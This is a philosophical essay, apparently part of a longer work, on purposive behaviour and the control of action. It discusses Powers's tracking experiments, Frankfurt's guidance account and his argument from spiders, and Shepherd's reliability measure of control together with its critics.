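William Powers, a physicist and electrical engineer, looked for the goal inside the system. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), he argued that a diagram in Wiener's *Cybernetics* had misled a generation of life scientists. An arrow labelled "input" enters the loop from outside, and psychologists took it for a stimulus. It actually represents the reference signal, the value that the system compares with what it senses. Engineers draw it as an input because a person sets the value, for instance by turning a thermostat's dial. Powers argued that nobody outside an organism can set this value, and that the organism generates its own reference signals, which are what we call its purposes.

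*A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter on Powers's work, compares a car's cruise control with a human driver. Both hold the car at 65 miles an hour by comparing its speed with a reference value. Anyone can change the cruise control's value by pressing a button. A passenger can only ask the driver to slow down, and he may speed up to annoy her. This difference gives some support to the complaint, also made by Hans Jonas, that machines have no goals of their own.

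On this view an organism varies what it does in order to control what it senses. The driver keeps the needle at 65 by moving the pedal up and down as the road rises and falls. This suggests a way to find out what someone is controlling, which Powers called the test for the controlled quantity. An experimenter guesses that a person is controlling some quantity and disturbs it. If the person is not controlling it, it should vary as much as the disturbance and the person's movements would make it vary if they were independent. If it varies far less, something is cancelling the disturbance. The experimenter then stops the person from sensing the quantity and checks that control breaks down.

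Powers demonstrated this with six tracking tasks. A practised subject held a stick that moved a bar of light, the cursor, up and down a screen. A computer added a slowly changing random disturbance, so the cursor's position was always the sum of the stick's position and the disturbance. The subject saw only the cursor and had no other way to sense the disturbance. Most runs lasted about a minute.

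In the first task, the subject kept the cursor level with the centre of the screen. The cursor typically strayed by about 2% of the full scale, and the stick's movements were nearly a mirror image of the disturbance. In the second task, the subject chose a different position and held the cursor there equally well, so neither the apparatus nor the experimenter had determined the target position. In the third, the subject made the cursor move in a slow rhythm. Judging by eye, Powers found that the cursor kept its rhythm when the disturbance began, while the stick started to move irregularly.

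Simple algebra shows how a subject can cancel most of a disturbance by responding only to the error that remains. Suppose the disturbance alone would push the cursor a distance *d* from its target, and the subject pushes back by 30 times the remaining error *e*. Then *e* = *d* − 30*e*, so *e* = *d*/31, and a disturbance that would move the cursor 31 millimetres leaves an error of 1 millimetre. Powers estimated a factor of at least 30 for most practised subjects. Making such a large correction in one jump would throw the hand wildly off course, but Powers calculated that the loop is stable if the hand moves only a small fraction of the way towards the position set by the error at each step. With a factor of 30, the loop settles fastest when the fraction is 1/31 and begins to oscillate endlessly at 2/31.

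The fourth task altered the link between stick and cursor, so that the same stick movement had different effects in different parts of the stick's range. Most subjects did not notice the change and performed as well as before. A plot of their stick movements against the disturbance now formed a curve, and Powers could predict its shape from the altered link alone. He warned psychologists that a regular relation between stimulus and response may reveal only how a person's surroundings work.

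The last two tasks bear on Scheffler's difficulty of multiple goals. In the first, the screen showed four cursors, each with its own disturbance. The stick moved all four at once, two of them in the opposite direction to the others. Subjects picked one cursor and held it steady while the other three wandered. An observer who saw only the stick could not easily have told which cursor they had chosen, but the test identified it. When Powers covered that cursor with cardboard, subjects lost control of it, while covering the others had no effect. In the final task, subjects controlled a relation instead, for example by keeping two cursors level with each other while both moved up and down. Powers counted at least 16 aspects of the display that a subject could control in this way, one at a time.

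In these tasks, the position of the stick normally correlated above 0.99 with the disturbance, which the subject could not see, and below 0.1 with the controlled quantity, which the subject was watching. Its correlations with quantities the subject was not controlling ranged from 0 to 0.8. A psychologist who relied on correlations to identify the stimulus guiding the hand would therefore have rejected the correct one. Powers does not report how many people took part, and he presented the tasks as demonstrations of principle that others could easily repeat. They show convincingly that people can control a quantity they have selected, but not that all purposeful behaviour works this way.

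The test also detects only successful control, which matters for the cat. If someone secretly disconnected the stick, the cursor would wander as much as chance predicts, and the test would show no control, although the subject would still be trying. An experimenter could nudge the cat aside, watch it return, and so establish that it is controlling its view of the mousehole. But the cat is not keeping a mouse in any position, so the experimenter has no such position to disturb.

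### What an inner goal settles

Powers's theory can still account for the empty mousehole, even if his test cannot, because a reference signal can exist when nothing matches it. Frederick Adams proposed in 1979 that a feedback system gets its signals from a representation of the target rather than the target itself. The cat can then represent a mouse and detect that what it senses doesn't match, even if there are no mice in the house. This solves the problem of the missing goal object. It might also solve the problem of multiple goals, because the cat may represent a mouse and not a bowl of cream, even if it would crouch the same way for either.

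Both solutions depend on what makes an inner state represent one thing and not another. For a thermostat, Adams suggested that the position of the dial represents the target. But a thermostat with a slightly bent mechanism might be set to 20 degrees and always bring the room to 18. If the goal is 20, this seems to be because a person printed that number on the dial, and Taylor's complaint about human purposes applies again. If the goal is 18, because the mechanism brings the room to that temperature, then behaviour determines the goal after all, and a bent thermostat cannot miss its target. The bird that only wounds its prey raised the same problem.

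Tugby reports that some critics think it absurd to say that a thermostat represents anything, except as a metaphor. They point out that representing what does not exist is typical of minds, and the cat has to do exactly this. A defender could restrict the theory to systems with richer representations. But a cat that represents a mouse as something to catch, and the hole as a place where one may appear, has something very like Taylor's tacit desire and tacit belief. The repaired theory would then be close to the account of Taylor, its first critic, and neither account mentions experience.

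A good theory of representation could explain what a reflex is directed towards, but it would not make the reflex an action. If the pupil reflex had a reference value for the amount of light reaching the eye, that value would determine what the reflex is directed towards, even on a night too dark for the pupil to let in that much light. But the widening of the pupil would still not be something the person does.

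## Frankfurt's guidance account and the argument from spiders

The pupil of a person's eye can adjust towards a goal without the person doing anything. In *The Problem of Action*, Frankfurt (1978) kept the idea of adjustment but asked who or what is responsible for it. He argued against the causal theory, which identifies actions by what causes them. He supposed that actions have causes as often as other events do, but denied that a particular kind of causal history is any part of what makes an event an action.

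One of Frankfurt's complaints was deviant causation. He thought that, whichever causes a theorist picks, it is easy to find a case in which they produce a mere bodily movement, as the climber's want and belief do when they unnerve him. Another complaint was about how people know that they are acting. If an action differs from a mere movement only in what came before it, a woman stirring soup can know that she is stirring it only from her understanding of how her arm came to move, not from her awareness of what is happening now.

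Frankfurt also held that a person who is acting is necessarily "in touch with the movements of his body", in a way that he is not when his body moves without his making it move. A theory about earlier causes leaves this out, since it is consistent with the woman losing all connection with her arm at the moment it starts to move.

A causal theorist can reply that the causes may continue to act after the movement starts. Butterfill's lecture notes *Frankfurt's Further Objections to Causal Theories of Action* give the example of someone swimming the Channel. Her intention keeps her swimming, and if she drops it she climbs aboard the boat. Butterfill also doubts that Davidson held the kind of theory Frankfurt was attacking. But Aguilar (2021) argues that a causal theorist who appeals to intentions that guide an action throughout must correctly identify which intentions do the guiding, and must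 recognise that their content is of limited use in showing that an action is under guidance.

Frankfurt explains being in touch with one's movements in terms of adjustment and does not mention feeling. Someone who thinks that acting requires experience might take his remark as support, because being in touch with a movement sounds like feeling it. But feeling a movement is not enough to make it an action, since the climber can feel his hand opening even though opening it is not something he does.

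### Whose adjustments they are

Frankfurt first defines behaviour as purposive when adjustments compensate for forces that would otherwise interfere with its course, and when whatever explains the interference does not also explain the adjustments. If someone bumps a waiter's elbow and his tray tilts, the bump explains the tilt, but not why the waiter's arm then levels the tray. A separate mechanism, ready to correct tilts before the bump occurred, explains the levelling.

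The second condition plays a similar role to Ernest Nagel's requirement that a system's variables be independent. It is presumably meant to exclude cases like a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after a push. Whether it does depends on what we count as explaining the ball's position. If the push alone explains why the ball is partway up the side, the ball seems to meet the condition, because the push doesn't explain its return. But if the explanation includes the slope and gravity, the ball fails the condition, because they also explain the return.

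The widening of a person's pupils when the light fades is purposive by this definition. For Frankfurt, an action is a purposive movement that the agent guides. He denies that the widening is an action, because we cannot identify the person with the mechanism that guides it. His account correctly excludes the pupils' movement, but it relies on a distinction between guidance by the agent and guidance by a mechanism inside her, which he leaves largely unexplained.

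An agent can guide a movement without adjusting it. Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction, so he never intervenes. The car still moves under his guidance, because he is prepared to intervene if necessary and could do so more or less effectively. Similarly, when a person raises her arm and nothing pushes it off course, the mechanisms that would have corrected it stay inactive. This matters because, as Di Nucci (2013) explains in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, an account of action in terms of control would be circular if controlling a movement were itself something the agent had to do.

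It is less clear whether this account escapes Frankfurt's own objection to causal theories, that they make actions and mere happenings alike in themselves. Two arms might rise in exactly the same way, though only one has a mechanism ready to correct its movement. The difference between them would then lie in what would have happened if something had gone wrong. Frankfurt can at least reply that the mechanism stays ready throughout the movement, so the agent cannot lose her connection with her arm as soon as it starts to rise.

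Frankfurt calls a purposive movement that the agent guides an "intentional movement", and he identifies action with such movement. The term is confusing because he distinguishes intentional movement from intentional action, which the agent intends to perform. A man who drums his fingers without thinking about it makes an intentional movement in Frankfurt's sense, since he would adjust if his sleeve got in the way, but he need not have intended to drum them. Frankfurt grants spiders intentional movement but does not need to grant them intentional action. His argument against the causal theory works only if spiders can act without intentions.

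### The argument

Frankfurt's argument about spiders comes at the end of his paper. He thought discussions of action had concentrated too much on people, when many other creatures are also active in some movements and passive in others. His argument has four steps.

1. When a spider walks, it makes its legs move. If someone ties strings to its legs and moves them in the same pattern, the spider doesn't make them move.
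2. This contrast is the same as the contrast between a person raising her arm and someone else lifting it.
3. So whatever explains the contrast in people must also explain it in spiders.
4. So what marks action cannot be anything that spiders lack.

This argument counts against a particular theory only if spiders lack what the theory requires. In the notes *Frankfurt's Argument from Spiders*, Butterfill adds that spiders neither have intentions nor deliberate, and concludes that intention cannot explain the contrast even in people. Frankfurt himself draws a more general conclusion, ruling out any account that relies on "distinctive higher faculties" or on concepts that do not apply to spiders.

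The first step is hard to deny. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action follows Frankfurt and counts a spider's walk across a table as a low-level form of active doing, because the spider directly controls its legs and their movements have a purpose for it. The second step is much more controversial. A defender of Davidson could say that the two contrasts merely resemble each other, and that a theory of human action only needs to explain the human one.

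### Do spiders have intentions?

Research on spiders casts some doubt on the claim that they lack intentions. Butterfill's *Mind and Reality Lecture 12* discusses work on jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* that Robert Jackson and Fiona Cross described in *Spider Cognition* (2011). In one experiment, a spider started at the top of a central pole, where it could see a lure, a dead spider mounted in a lifelike posture, on one of two ramps. The experimenters chose the ramp at random. The gap was too wide to jump, so to reach the lure the spider had to climb down, walk across the floor and climb the correct one of two other poles. It could no longer see the lure once it had started down.

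The spiders chose the correct pole significantly more often than the wrong one, although they had never taken or seen these paths before. Some had to walk past the wrong pole first, and some had to start by walking directly away from the lure. A spider that headed only for what it could see would not manage this. Jackson and Cross concluded that *Portia* can plan ahead.

They also described how one species, *Portia labiata*, hunts spitting spiders in the Philippines. It usually makes a detour and approaches from behind, out of the line of fire. But if its prey is a female carrying eggs, it takes the quicker route from the front. She is less dangerous because she carries the eggs in her mouth and has to release them before she can spit. Butterfill does not think this shows planning, and the spider could have evolved a separate response to each kind of prey, though it could not so easily have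 evolved one to an arrangement of poles in a laboratory.

Planning a route may still fall short of having an intention. In 2019 the philosopher Denis Buehler wrote that he thought spiders very likely lack intentions that involve concepts, but that many animals without such intentions still control what they do. Butterfill concludes only that it would be foolish to assume we know that spiders have no intentions. He then poses a dilemma for Frankfurt. If spiders have intentions, Frankfurt's argument fails to show that action can occur without them. If they don't, some other kind of representation must guide their legs, and there seems less reason to think that the contrast in spiders is the same as the one in people.

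Frankfurt could accept the second alternative. Bats and bees have very different wings, but the difference between flying and being blown about by the wind is the same for both. Guidance might likewise be the same thing in different animals, even if different inner states make it possible. Intention could then guide a person's arm without being what makes the movement an action. But showing this would require an account of guidance that covers both spiders and people, and Frankfurt offers only the beginnings of one.

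Human examples may also be enough, without spiders, to show that action doesn't require intention. Kent Bach argued in 1978 that people do some things too automatically for them to be intentional, such as scratching an itch or ducking under a flying object. A causal theorist can answer that a person who ducks has a very brief intention to duck, but then has to explain what that intention is apart from the ducking.

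### Do spiders have experiences?

For the same argument to show that acting does not require experience, spiders would have to lack experience, and Frankfurt does not argue that they do. Experience also isn't obviously one of his higher faculties, since a creature might feel its legs moving without being able to deliberate about where to go.

Scientists have not settled whether spiders have experiences. The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, launched by a group of scientists and philosophers in 2024, holds that there is at least a realistic possibility of experience in many invertebrates, including insects, cephalopods such as octopuses, and decapods such as crabs. It does not name spiders, but they are arthropods, like insects and crabs, and *Portia*'s detours make it difficult to treat them as obviously simpler than those animals. A realistic possibility is far from a finding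 that spiders have experiences, but it means we can't simply assume that they don't.

A defender of Frankfurt might say that experience cannot be what makes a walking spider different from a puppet, because we can all tell the two apart without knowing whether spiders feel anything. But people could tell water from oil long before anyone had heard of hydrogen, which is part of what water is. When we call the spider's walking active, we may also be tacitly assuming that it feels something. If we became certain that spiders had no experiences, some of us might decide that the walking spider was more like the puppet than we had thought.

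In *The View from Nowhere*, Thomas Nagel (1986) agrees that the question of what action is applies even to spiders. He finds that action seems to disappear when we describe the world objectively, as nerve impulses and muscle movements, and that adding sensations, perceptions and feelings to the description does not bring it back. If he is right, experience is not sufficient for action, but it could still be necessary.

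### The coasting driver's intentions

Alfred Mele objected in 1997 that guidance depends on the same mental causes that Frankfurt hoped to do without. Frankfurt's coasting driver is supposed to be satisfied with the car's speed and direction. Mele argues that the driver could not be satisfied with them unless he had some relevant desire or intention about how the car moves. It is then natural to say that he is coasting because he wants to, and to understand "because" causally. He normally would not have coasted if he had not wanted or intended to.

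Di Nucci replies that Mele shows only that we can attribute an intention to coast, not that we must. The driver may intend only to get home, and he leaves the car alone because coasting does not interfere with this. He has no intention not to coast, but that isn't the same as intending to coast. The absence of an intention is not a mental state, so it cannot play the causal role that the theory requires. Di Nucci adds, following Jing Zhu, that even if the driver intends to coast, this intention might explain his coasting without causing it.

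He also borrows an argument from Carolina Sartorio about a bystander who fails to save a drowning child. She argues that the bystander fails to jump in because he did not form an intention to jump, not because he formed an intention to stay out. If the driver's coasting is likewise a failure to intervene, he coasts because he did not form an intention to intervene.

These replies succeed against the claim that the driver needs an intention to coast, but they do much less against Mele's broader point. Sartorio's argument may explain why the driver leaves the wheel alone, but guidance also requires him to be ready to take it, and something has to determine when he would. Di Nucci concedes that this might be the intention to get home. Without any goal, the driver would have no reason to treat one direction as a mistake and another as fine. So guidance seems to need some state that sets a standard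 for the movement, even if that state need not start the movement or describe it in detail.

### Too many guides

Others object that guidance is too easy to have. Suppose a physiotherapist is moving a patient's arm up and down, holding it loosely enough that the patient could stop the movement at any time. One recent critic of guidance theories argues that if being able to intervene is enough for guidance, the patient is raising her own arm, which is plainly wrong.

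Frankfurt's original definition does a little better here than versions that require only an ability to stop, because it requires a readiness to make adjustments that tend to ensure the movement is completed. If someone knocks the arm off course, the physiotherapist will bring it back, while the patient may do nothing. But a cooperative patient might be ready to take over if the physiotherapist's grip slipped, and until it slips, she still isn't the one raising her arm. Perhaps she is letting it rise, as the driver lets his car roll, and letting something happen can be an action. Frankfurt's account would then need a way to distinguish letting a movement happen from making it happen.

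Adding further conditions does not easily solve the problem:

- **An intention.** The patient may fully intend that her arm go up and down, and the physiotherapist is still the one moving it.
- **Knowledge.** The patient knows what is happening to her arm. A condition of this kind also gives the wrong answer about mistakes. A man who means to make Irish Breakfast tea may spoon Darjeeling from a clearly labelled tin. He could have noticed and he could have stopped, but he is not making Darjeeling intentionally.
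- **Production by the agent's own motor system.** This excludes the physiotherapist, but it makes the movement's status depend on its causes, which is what guidance was meant to avoid.

The critic prefers Anscombe's approach, on which an agent knows without observation what she is doing and why. The patient has no such knowledge of the physiotherapist's movements, since she learns of them from what she feels and sees. The approach handles this case but has difficulty with Frankfurt's spider, which presumably doesn't know why it is crossing the table. The account would have to deny that the spider acts or explain its activity in some other way.

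Di Nucci is more willing to accept that several agents can guide one event. In his example, Ian shoots at Jen, and an invisible superhero seizes the bullet in flight and steers it exactly where Ian had aimed. Everything goes according to Ian's plan, yet Di Nucci concludes that the superhero killed Jen and Ian did not, because Ian did not control the bullet. This is a good case against theories that try to exclude deviant causation by making the agent's plan more detailed. But if the superhero only watches because he does not need to intervene, Di Nucci suggests that both he and Ian may have guidance, and that both may have killed Jen intentionally. We might well blame the superhero for not saving her, but it is much harder to believe that he shot her. Similarly, having a second brake pedal does not mean that a driving instructor is driving the car whenever her pupil is.

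### Guidance and the ability to do otherwise

Frankfurt is even better known for an earlier paper, *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), which attacks the principle that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have acted differently. In a common later version of his example, Black wants Jones to kill Smith. If Black sees that Jones is about to decide against it, he will manipulate Jones's brain to make him decide to kill Smith and do it. But Jones kills Smith for his own reasons, and Black never intervenes. Jones seems fully responsible, even though he would have killed Smith either way.

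Di Nucci, in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, argues that this example is incompatible with the guidance account. If Black had taken over Jones's brain, Jones could not have prevented or adjusted what his body did. He would have had no guidance over it, so by Frankfurt's later standard he would not have killed Smith. Black would have killed Smith, using Jones as a policeman uses a baton. Jones therefore kills Smith only if Black does not intervene, and the example no longer shows that Jones couldn't have avoided killing Smith.

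Di Nucci considers the reply that Black might intervene only briefly, like a passenger who grabs the wheel just long enough to make the car take an exit. He answers that Jones was about to spare Smith and would go back to that plan as soon as he regained control, so Black would have to keep intervening, which amounts to taking over.

This answer is not convincing. If Black changes Jones's decision, Jones need not want to change it back. He may then find Smith, aim, and correct his aim when Smith moves, without further help. On the guidance account these movements are his actions, because Frankfurt insists that whether a person guides a movement does not depend on what came before it. The two papers conflict only if Black has to control the movements themselves.

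Other philosophers conclude more generally that nothing counts as an action unless the agent had the power to avoid it. Shabo, in *Agency without Avoidability*, defends Frankfurt's example against this view, which he attributes to Helen Steward and Maria Alvarez. Frankfurt's definition of guidance does not obviously commit Frankfurt to the view. The driver must be able to keep the car on course, which he might be able to do on a road with no exits and nowhere to stop.

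## Shepherd's account: control as repeatable success at a plan

Frankfurt's coasting driver guides his car because he can correct its course. Frankfurt doesn't say how reliably the driver must be able to do this, or in what conditions. Someone who could keep the car on a dry road might be unable to do so on ice. Shepherd builds his account around these questions. For him, an agent has control when she can carry out a plan repeatedly in varying circumstances, and her degree of control depends on how often she succeeds.

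Unlike Frankfurt, Shepherd is a causal theorist, so the plan must help to cause the behaviour. He compares his method to engineering a concept rather than describing how people ordinarily use the word "control", and he accepts some departures from that usage if the result helps us to understand agents. He can therefore accept odd verdicts, several of which his critics have pointed out.

### Plans and plan-states

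Controlled behaviour is always controlled relative to a plan-state. A plan-state must represent something as to be done, and so set a goal. It must also help move the agent towards that goal, and not by accident, so its content has to include a way of getting there. Finally, it must be a state of the agent and not of a subsystem. Shepherd thinks the processing in a person's early visual system is probably controlled, but not by her. To tell the agent's states from a subsystem's, he relies on an intuitive understanding on which intentions, beliefs and fears belong to the agent, but the states that regulate how she updates her long-term memory do not.

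Intentions are the clearest plan-states, but Shepherd leaves open whether urges, emotions and even some perceptual states qualify. A plan does not have to take the form of a sentence, since an animal might represent one with something like a map or a mental image. A spider without intentions could therefore have plan-states. But a mental picture of a scene is not enough by itself, because it might specify a goal but does not specify any steps towards it. To have a plan-state, an agent must also be able to carry out at least part of the plan in some circumstances.

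Shepherd adapts the philosopher Myles Brand's 1986 model of the structure of plans. Brand represents a plan as an ordered triple, ⟨*A*, *h*, *g*⟩, where *A* is a set of action types, *h* orders them by which depends on which, and *g* picks out the results that are the plan's goals. In a plan for shaving, *A* includes applying the cream and using the razor, and *h* puts the cream first. Brand included *g* because two people can share the rest of a plan and still have different goals. If two cooks follow the same recipe, one to have a cake and the other to test the recipe, and the cake is bad, the first has failed but the second may have learned what they needed to know about the recipe.

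The goal in Brand's triple, like the reference signal in Powers's theory, determines what counts as success, even when an observer could interpret the behaviour in several ways. Shepherd therefore also needs an account of what makes a state represent one goal rather than another, which he leaves to others.

Behaviour can match one part of a plan and not another. Shepherd's young son once planned to eat a cherry sweet by snatching it from his father's hand and putting it in his mouth. Even a perfect snatch would not have got him one, because his father was holding a cola sweet. We can therefore assess separately how well someone carries out the steps of a plan, how well she keeps to their order, and whether she reaches the goal.

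### Measuring control

Shepherd defines the possession of control as follows. An agent has control to degree *DR*, with respect to a plan-state *P*, a level *L* of match to the plan, and circumstances *C*, if and only if:

- she reaches *L* in a fraction *DR* of the cases in *C*;
- those cases form a well-selected set; and
- in each of them, *P* is among the causes of what she does.

Shepherd's example is Bill, who throws darts in 100 different circumstances, each time intending to hit the bullseye. He hits it 11 times, so his degree of control is 0.11 for a perfect match. He gets within an inch 46 times and within five inches 82 times, so his degrees of control for those looser matches are 0.46 and 0.82. Throws Bill makes without the intention don't count, because the plan-state has no causal role in them.

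A set of circumstances is well selected if it would help us build a causal model of the agent in the kind of situation that interests us. It must be large enough that adding more cases makes no real difference to the result. Whoever selects it must also specify what stays fixed, what varies and, in some cases, by how much. In *The Shape of Agency by Joshua Shepherd*, a review for *Mind*, Carlotta Pavese notices that the definition as it stands implies that an agent has no control at all if a theorist chooses the circumstances badly. Pavese repairs this by defining control only relative to a well-selected set, so that a bad choice has no bearing on whether the agent has control.

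The choice of circumstances matters a great deal in Shepherd's case of Frankie, a baseball player who has never hit a home run. When his coach puts a ball on a stand, he hits the stand more often than the ball. After watching a film about believing in oneself, Frankie shuts his eyes, intends to swing hard and hit a home run, and does both. His intention helped to cause what he intended, but if the pitch had been slightly faster or lower, he would almost certainly have missed. Shepherd gives no figures, so the success rates in this table are invented. Frankie has the same intention throughout.

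| Circumstances | Swings hard | Hits the ball | Hits a home run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The home run and one miss | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 pitches that differ slightly in speed and height | 98% | 6% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 pitches from a machine that always puts the ball where he hit it | 98% | 60% | 25% |

The set with two members is too small to be informative, since one more miss would lower the home-run rate from 50% to 33%. Across the 1,000 varied pitches, Frankie has almost no control over hitting a home run but excellent control over swinging hard. With the machine he hits 250 home runs because the pitches no longer vary, not because he has become a better batter. Both larger sets could be well selected, since the varied pitches measure how he would do in a game and the machine's pitches measure how consistent his swing is.

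Shepherd denies that Frankie must have a single basic level of control. Pooling the two larger sets would give a home-run rate of 12.6%, which is not Frankie's rate either in a game or in front of the machine. Shepherd prefers to keep the results separate, as a profile of how the agent performs when different things vary.

A profile of this kind records how often an agent succeeds but does not explain why. Kim Frost raised this point at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association, in a discussion published as *APA Author meets critics for Joshua Shepherd, The Shape of Agency* (Frost, Paul and Shepherd 2021). Shepherd's book identifies control itself with whatever set of causal properties produces the successes, and suggests that these properties are dispositions to behave in certain ways in certain circumstances. Frost accepts that a causal model can be useful without a deeper theory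 of what such dispositions are, but doubts that the model alone explains what agency is.

### From control to causing in the right way

Shepherd uses this measure of control to address deviant causation. He thinks an intention causes behaviour in the right way when the agent succeeds by a route that normally leads to success. This requires choosing the circumstances more carefully, because the question is now about one particular event. Suppose Tormund is both anxious and well rested. He usually does badly when he is anxious and well when he is rested, so his success today looks like a fluke if we compare it with other times he was anxious, and normal if we compare it with other times he was rested. Shepherd therefore starts from Tormund's actual situation, includes everything about it that makes a causal difference, and then considers how situations of that type may vary. He calls the resulting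 circumstances a comprehensive set.

A plan-state causes an agent's behaviour non-deviantly if, relative to this set, the behaviour matches the plan about as well as the agent's behaviour normally does, comes about by a causal route that leads to that level of match often enough when the agent takes it, and has the plan-state among its causes. Shepherd requires no particular mechanism, such as the link between intention and attention that Wu relies on, because he expects the routes to differ greatly between kinds of agent and action.

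These conditions distinguish two ear-wigglers whom the philosopher Erasmus Mayr presented as a problem for related theories. One man can wiggle his ears, but only in a single way. The other cannot wiggle his at all, but he intends to, and by a fluke his intention makes them move. In both cases the ears would have stayed still without the intention, and neither man could have made them move faster or slower by intending to. Shepherd answers that Mayr has not considered enough circumstances. If both men try many more times, the first will usually succeed and the second will not.

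Davidson's climber is a more difficult case. He wishes to be rid of the man on his rope, and the wish unnerves him so much that he lets go. If nerves make climbers freeze at least as often as they make them let go, then they are an unreliable way of loosening his grip, and Shepherd can call the loosening deviant. But it may be very easy to drop a rope. Shepherd imagines an angel balanced on a pin so that any movement will make it fall. The angel's intentions produce only random movements, but whenever it intends to fall, it falls. Shepherd accepts that these falls are non-deviant, because the angel's plan doesn't specify a way of falling and every route works.

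Sarah Paul objects that, on this account, many standard examples of deviance would no longer count as deviant. An unnerved climber can easily drop a rope, and a nervous man at a party can easily spill his drink. Paul thinks that, however easy the task, it matters whether the content of the plan explains the movement by making sense of it or by unnerving the agent. Shepherd replies that the usual examples are not cases of easy success. We call the jittery spill deviant because we compare it with a more controlled way of spilling, which may have been part of the man's plan. He adds that there is no real distinction between making sense of a movement and unnerving the agent if both would produce the same behaviour in every slightly different circumstance.

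This reply is hard to accept. Suppose that whenever an actress intends to blush, the thought of blushing embarrasses her, and so she blushes. If she knows this and uses it, we might well say that she makes herself blush. If she doesn't know it, her blushing is just as reliable, but it is much less clear that it is something she does. Requiring reliability therefore excludes flukes, but not obviously every causal route that bypasses the agent.

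Frost asks whether Shepherd has solved the problem of deviance or moved past it. Building a causal model of an agent requires deciding which features of the situation matter and which routes count as the same. Frost suspects that these decisions rely on already knowing which cases are deviant, and notes that Shepherd does not try to show otherwise. If Frost is right, the account may still be useful for predicting what agents do, but it doesn't define "causing in the right way" without relying on that knowledge. Shepherd answers that it is a mistake to look for a special feature that makes causation non-deviant, and that solving the problem means understanding how to move past it.

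### Intentional action

An agent exercises control when her behaviour matches her plan to some degree and she achieves this non-deviantly. Intentional action, put simply, is the exercise of enough control in following a good plan. In full, Shepherd requires that:

1. a relevant plan-state causes the behaviour;
2. the behaviour comes close enough to a relevant part of the plan;
3. it does so because the agent exercised control;
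4. it comes close enough to the type of action in question; and
5. the plan is good, in that following it is a reliable way of doing that type of action in circumstances like these.

Shepherd illustrates these conditions with the basketball player LeBron James, who plans to fly from Cleveland to Los Angeles. He tells his driver the right airport, finds the right plane and arrives, so he has gone to Los Angeles intentionally. If he had boarded the wrong plane and strong winds had blown it to Los Angeles, he would have reached his goal, but not because he was in control. If someone had drugged him and carried him there asleep, it is doubtful whether he would have gone there intentionally, even though he had said he meant to.

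The account leaves less room than Frankfurt's for actions that are not intentional. When someone absently moves his toes while reading, Shepherd asks whether the movement comes from a state that belongs to the person. If it comes from vague discomfort and an urge to move, it is an intentional action, though a trivial one. If it comes from a reflex or electrical noise in the motor cortex, it is not an action at all. Shepherd is similarly reluctant to call side effects actions. A sniper who knows that his shot will alert the enemy, but does not plan to alert them, does so knowingly but not intentionally. Shepherd sees no need to call alerting the enemy an action.

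### Clumsy success

Frost's main objection is that an agent can do something intentionally with very little control. His example, from Shepherd's own book, is a shot in the last game of Shepherd's school basketball career. An opponent jumped nervously with his back to the basket and flipped the ball up at a terrible angle. A wild spin carried it in, and the shot won the game. Shepherd denies that his opponent made the shot intentionally. Frost replies that the shot was clumsy, but not like winning a lottery. The player threw the ball towards the basket because he knew where it was and wanted to score.

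Shepherd grants all this but still denies that the player made the shot intentionally, though he allows that other aspects of what the player did were intentional. This seems reasonable, since the player intentionally threw the ball towards the basket and the spin carried it in. But Frost gives a more troubling case. A man with late-stage Parkinson's disease wants to kill someone, fires blindly and spasmodically into a dark room where he hopes his victim is, and kills him. It is natural to call this an intentional killing, but on Shepherd's account it apparently isn't, because the man would miss nearly every time.

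Shepherd answers that moral judgements should not guide a theory of intentional action, and that we may hold the gunman just as responsible for the death without calling the killing intentional. Shepherd is right that blame does not always require an intentional action, as the sniper shows. But the sniper had no plan to alert anyone, whereas the gunman planned the death and pulled the trigger to bring it about. People who call the killing intentional may be responding to that plan, and not only to how much he deserves blame.

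### Losing a lottery on purpose

Pavese raises the opposite objection, that Shepherd's account implies control where there is none. In Pavese's example, Alvin buys a lottery ticket because his father-in-law is running the lottery and would otherwise be displeased. He doesn't want the prize, and he is confident that he will lose because the odds of winning are so low. He plans to lose by buying a ticket, and this plan helps cause him to buy it. If one ticket in a million wins, he will lose in 999,999 cases out of a million. By Shepherd's measure, Alvin has far more control over losing the lottery than Bill has over hitting the bullseye. Pavese finds this absurd, because if we have any firm intuition about control, it is that nobody controls the outcome of a fair lottery.

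Shepherd's book discusses Mike, who wins $20 if he rolls two fair dice and gets anything except a double six. He succeeds with 35 of the 36 possible throws, or about 97% of the time. (Shepherd puts the figure close to 92%.) Alfred Mele and Paul Moser, who used this example in 1994, held that Mike does not control which sides land face up and so doesn't intentionally throw something other than a double six. Shepherd admits that crediting Mike with control is unintuitive, but thinks we should.

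Shepherd compares Mike with Nash, who makes 92% of his free throws in basketball. Nash could blame some of his misses on poor concentration, but other times he does everything he can and still misses, because a process that usually works has misfired. Nobody denies that he controls his shots. Most intentional actions include parts like this, with fixed odds, that the agent can neither inspect nor interfere with. Shepherd therefore concludes that we can require no more than reliability. He also denies that an agent must be able to improve the odds. Someone who sets off a device with a 92% chance of killing a person kills intentionally if it works, even though he cannot raise that chance.

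Pavese replies that Nash's case shows only that control doesn't require perfect reliability, not that reliability is enough. This seems correct. Nash would have missed if he had wanted to, whereas if Alvin had wanted to win, he would still have bought a ticket and almost certainly lost. Alvin's plan-state gets him to buy the ticket, but his wanting to lose rather than win makes no difference to the result. The same is true of Mike and the dice, while the person with the device could have spared his victim by leaving it alone.

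The philosopher John Bishop proposed in 1989 that an agent exercises control only if her behaviour would have varied to match a range of intentions. Shepherd objects that someone might be able to carry out one plan reliably in many circumstances but none of the slight variations on it. A weaker condition would avoid this objection by requiring only that the opposite aim would have led to a different result. Someone who can wiggle his ears in only one way would pass, since he could also keep them still. But this condition would need refining too, because Frankfurt's Jones fails it and still seems to control what he does. Jones kills Smith for his own reasons while Black stands ready to intervene, so he would have killed Smith even if he had been inclined to spare him.

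Shepherd measures control by how often an agent succeeds. By that measure, Alvin apparently loses the lottery intentionally, because buying a ticket is a reliable way of losing, while the gunman, who shoots to kill his victim, does not kill him intentionally. Most people would reverse both verdicts. Pavese's remedy is to make control depend on knowledge, since Alvin cannot know in advance that his ticket will lose.

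### Does planning need a prior plan?

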